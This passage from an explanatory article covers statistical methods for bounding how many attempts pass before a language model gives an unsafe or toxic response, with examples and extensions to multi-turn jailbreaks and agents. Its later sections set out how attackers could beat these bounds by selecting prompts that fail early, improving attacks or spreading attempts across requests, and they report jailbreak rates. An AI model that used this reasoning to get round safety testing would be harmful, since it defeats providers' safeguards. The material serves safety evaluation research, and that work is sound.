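The budgets are all or nothing because a shorter test might end before the candidate bound, leaving the bound's correctness unknown, and a longer one would use attempts beyond any bound under consideration. For a fixed total budget, the average weight is smallest when π(x) is proportional to 1/√f(x), up to a maximum of 1. Testers therefore include a prompt half as often if its test would be four times as long.

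Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts and a total budget of 75,000 responses. Half of the prompts look risky, with f(x) = 100, and half look safe, with f(x) = 400. The rule gives π = 0.5 for the risky-looking prompts and 0.25 for the safe-looking ones, so testers try about 250 of the first group and 125 of the second. Each failure then counts as two in the first group and four in the second.

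| Level τ | Bound if risky-looking | Failures before it | Bound if safe-looking | Failures before it | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 | 15 | 92 | 8 | 6.2% |
| 7% | 33 | 22 | 130 | 13 | 9.6% |
| 10% | 47 | 31 | 189 | 19 | 13.8% |

The predictor is too optimistic, because about 14% of prompts fail before its predicted 10% quantile. Of the three candidate levels, the method selects 7%. The resulting lower bound for a new prompt is 33 safe responses if the prompt looks risky and 130 if it looks safe.

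### The guarantee

Coverage is the probability that a new prompt does not fail before its bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to build the bounds, Davidov and colleagues prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / n).

Here α is the error rate allowed in step 4, δ is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, and γ is the largest possible weight. The result does not require an accurate predictor or independent responses. An attacker may therefore react to each refusal, as long as the same attack procedure produced the calibration data.

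The square root can be large. In the example above, where n is 1,000 and γ is 4, it is 0.33 at δ = 5%, so the nominal 90% bound has a guaranteed coverage of only 57%. Actual coverage will usually be much closer to 90%, since the formula allows for the worst case, but a developer who states a guarantee has to use the 57% figure.

The cap M also matters. Under the optimised budgets, γ is at most nM/B, where B is the total calibration budget, so

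M = γ × (average budget per prompt)

is the highest cap that keeps the weights below a chosen γ. If γ is 2 and testers can afford 100 responses per prompt on average, no prompt can get a bound above 200, however safe it is. This is the price of avoiding the growth laws that other forecasts use to go beyond the tested budget.

### Tests on synthetic data and toxic text

Davidov and colleagues first simulated 100,000 prompts with known risks. For 90% of them, the chance of an unsafe response was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and for the rest it was between one in a million and one in 100,000. The raw predictor's coverage was below the 90% target. A scheme that drew each budget at random, regardless of the prompt, did much worse when budgets were small. The optimised scheme's coverage stayed close to the target and varied least over 20 repetitions. Its bounds approached those of a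 perfect predictor as the budget grew.

However, coverage cannot have been close to 90% at every budget. In one set of these simulations, the smallest average budget was ten responses per prompt, with γ = 10, so the cap was 100. Even if every prompt had received a bound of 100, nearly 97% would have survived to it, so the bounds at that budget were valid but more cautious than necessary.

The test with a real language model used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, was given the first half of each sentence to complete. The event was the first completion that an automated classifier scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Nobody was trying to get around the model's safeguards, so the experiment measured accidental toxic output rather than jailbreaks.

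Here the raw predictor was too cautious, whereas in the simulation it was not cautious enough. The optimised method corrected this and kept coverage near 90% at every budget, with little variation over five repetitions. Its average bound grew with the budget and overtook the raw predictor's. The simple scheme again produced invalid bounds at small budgets.

With about 19,900 calibration prompts, γ = 2 and δ = 5%, the guarantee for this test is 4.4 percentage points below the 90% target. To guarantee 90%, the researchers would have had to calibrate for 94.4%, which would nearly halve the bound for a prompt with constant risk.

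Davidov and colleagues sampled roughly 25 million of the experiment's 30 million responses before calibration, 500 for each of about 49,700 training prompts. The efficient budgets in step 2 apply only to the calibration prompts. A developer could not easily generate as much training data for a large model, or for attacks in which every attempt is a long conversation. The researchers say they are working on how to allocate the training budget better.

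### Budgets that react to the responses

The proof assumes conditionally independent censoring, which rules out budgets that depend on the model's answers. Suppose 100 runs have identical predictor inputs and a candidate bound of 11. No run fails in the first five attempts, but by then the model is clearly wavering in 50 runs and refusing firmly in the other 50. In the next five attempts, 30% of the wavering runs and 2% of the firm ones would fail, so the bound's true error rate is 16%.

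If testers drop all the firm runs and treat the rest as a random sample, they estimate an error rate of 30%. If they drop the wavering runs instead, they estimate 2% and accept a lower bound on the number of safe responses that is far too high.

The remedy described earlier for abandoned runs, continuing a random share of them, also works here. Suppose testers continue every wavering run and a random fifth of the firm ones. They expect 15 failures among the wavering runs, each counted once, and 0.2 among the firm runs, each counted five times. This gives the correct expected total of 16, and the testers avoid up to 200 of the remaining 500 attempts.

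More generally, if s₁, s₂ and so on are the recorded probabilities of continuing after each attempt, a failure at attempt t gets the weight

1 / (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₍t₋₁₎).

Each probability may depend on everything the testers have seen so far, but the draw must not depend on responses they have not seen. Every probability before the candidate bound must be above zero. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a single failure with a weight of 100 can determine the result.

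In May 2026, Shai Feldman and Yaniv Romano, who helped develop the original method, published *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?*. The paper introduces DAPRO, a method that allocates the budget dynamically during multi-turn conversations. This flexibility is most valuable there because a tester can learn a lot from the first few turns but can't use that information if the budget is fixed in advance.

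### Online bounds for agents

Maor Lotan and colleagues have since extended this work to tasks that arrive one at a time. Their method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions an AI agent will need to complete each task. The agent should finish within that bound 90% of the time.

PROBE builds on an earlier rule that adjusts the quantile level after every task:

new τ = τ + η(α − e).

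Here e is 1 if the agent took longer than the bound (a success) and 0 otherwise (a miss), and η is a step size. The next bound is the predicted quantile at level 1 − τ, so a lower τ makes it more cautious. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers τ by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. τ stays steady when there are nine successes for every miss, which is the target rate.

Running every task to its bound would be too expensive, so testers run only some of them, each with a known probability π, and divide e by π. If π is 0.1, one observed miss counts as ten and lowers τ by 0.099 at once, almost to zero. PROBE therefore adds a predicted probability of a miss, ρ. When testers skip a task, they use ρ in place of e. When they run it, they use

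e/π + ρ(1 − 1/π).

The average of this feedback equals the true probability of a miss even if ρ is wrong. An accurate ρ reduces the variance of the feedback, but only by about 9% in this example, where the true probability is 10%. PROBE also chooses π for each task to reduce the expected shortfall in coverage, and keeps τ above zero.

Maor Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software engineering, medical document retrieval and instruction following, with a coverage target of 90%. In the retrieval test, which had 1,000 steps, ten repetitions and an average budget of 25 iterations per task, the raw predictor's bounds were too low. The earlier rule with weighted feedback exceeded the coverage target, and its bounds were higher than necessary. PROBE's coverage was close to 90%, with much tighter bounds. The software engineering results followed the same pattern.

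The formal guarantee is again weaker than the results. It applies to average coverage over the whole stream of tasks and subtracts several error terms. One of them allows for random variation in the weighted feedback. With 1,000 tasks, a minimum π of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that term alone is about 25 percentage points.

None of these experiments involved a jailbreak, although Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest that the framework could also apply to unsafe behaviour. An upper bound on the time to a jailbreak would mainly help someone planning an attack or a red-team exercise. For many models the bound would be infinite, because no finite number can cover 90% of runs if more than 10% never end in a jailbreak. Qwen3-Next, the weakest agent in Talokar and colleagues' English tests, was jailbroken on about 85% of prompts within ten strategies, so even its 90% upper bound would exceed ten.

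A provider would need an online version of the lower bound, which could adapt to new attacks only after some had succeeded. If a new method broke every prompt on the first attempt, the simple rule with the step size above would take 12 failures to lower τ from 10% to zero, and the bounds could be wrong until then.

### Averages, selection and attackers

A 90% lower predictive bound guarantees coverage only on average over prompts. If 90% of prompts are in English and have 95% coverage, and the rest are in Telugu and have 45% coverage, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The guarantee holds even though 55% of the Telugu prompts fail before their bound.

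Selecting prompts by their bounds is risky for the same reason. Davidov and colleagues warn that prompts with especially high or low bounds may not have the stated coverage as a group. A provider that relaxed its checks on the 200 prompts with the highest bounds out of 1,000 would be relying on the predictions most likely to be too optimistic. Overall coverage of 90% allows 100 of the 1,000 prompts to fail before their bounds. If all 100 were among the selected 200, coverage in that group would be 50%.

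The proof requires new prompts to be drawn at random from the same population as the calibration prompts, but an attacker looks for prompts whose bounds are wrong. An attacker who could reliably recognise the 10% of prompts that fail before their bounds could use only those, and the bounds would be wrong every time.

Better attacks make the bound too high even without such selection. Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, which gives a bound of 106, and an improved version raises the chance to 1%. The probability of surviving to attempt 106 drops from 90% to 35%. Testers can account for a known attack by including it in the calibration runs, but they can't include one that hasn't been invented yet.

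The bound applies to only one prompt at a time, which matters if it is used to set usage limits, as Davidov and colleagues suggest. In the example with p = 0.001, if a provider allows 105 attempts per prompt, an attacker with seven different forbidden requests has a 52% chance of getting an unsafe response to at least one, assuming outcomes are independent across requests. With 100 requests, the attacker is almost certain to succeed.

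Missed failures also inflate the bound. If the true risk is 0.1% per attempt and the classifier misses 70% of harmful responses, the apparent 90% bound is 352 attempts, but the actual chance of making 352 attempts without a harmful response is about 70%.

### Valid bounds that are useless

The first failure can't come before attempt 1, so a lower bound of 1 for every prompt has 100% coverage but guarantees no safe responses. For easily broken models, it may be the only valid bound that is the same for every prompt. In the GPT-4.1-mini tests used for the SABER forecasts, random text changes had a fitted average success rate of about 15% on the first attempt. A bound of 2 for every prompt would therefore have about 85% coverage, below the 90% target.

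A predictor can do better only by identifying which requests are easy to break, so that it can give those a bound of 1 and the others a higher one. Calibration makes the bounds valid on average, but their usefulness depends on how well the predictor separates these requests from the rest.

Researchers should therefore report the size of the bounds as well as their coverage, and the mean size alone is not enough. If a random tenth of prompts get a bound of one million and the rest get a bound of 1, coverage is at least 90% and the mean bound is about 100,000. The median bound is 1, which shows that most prompts have no useful bound.
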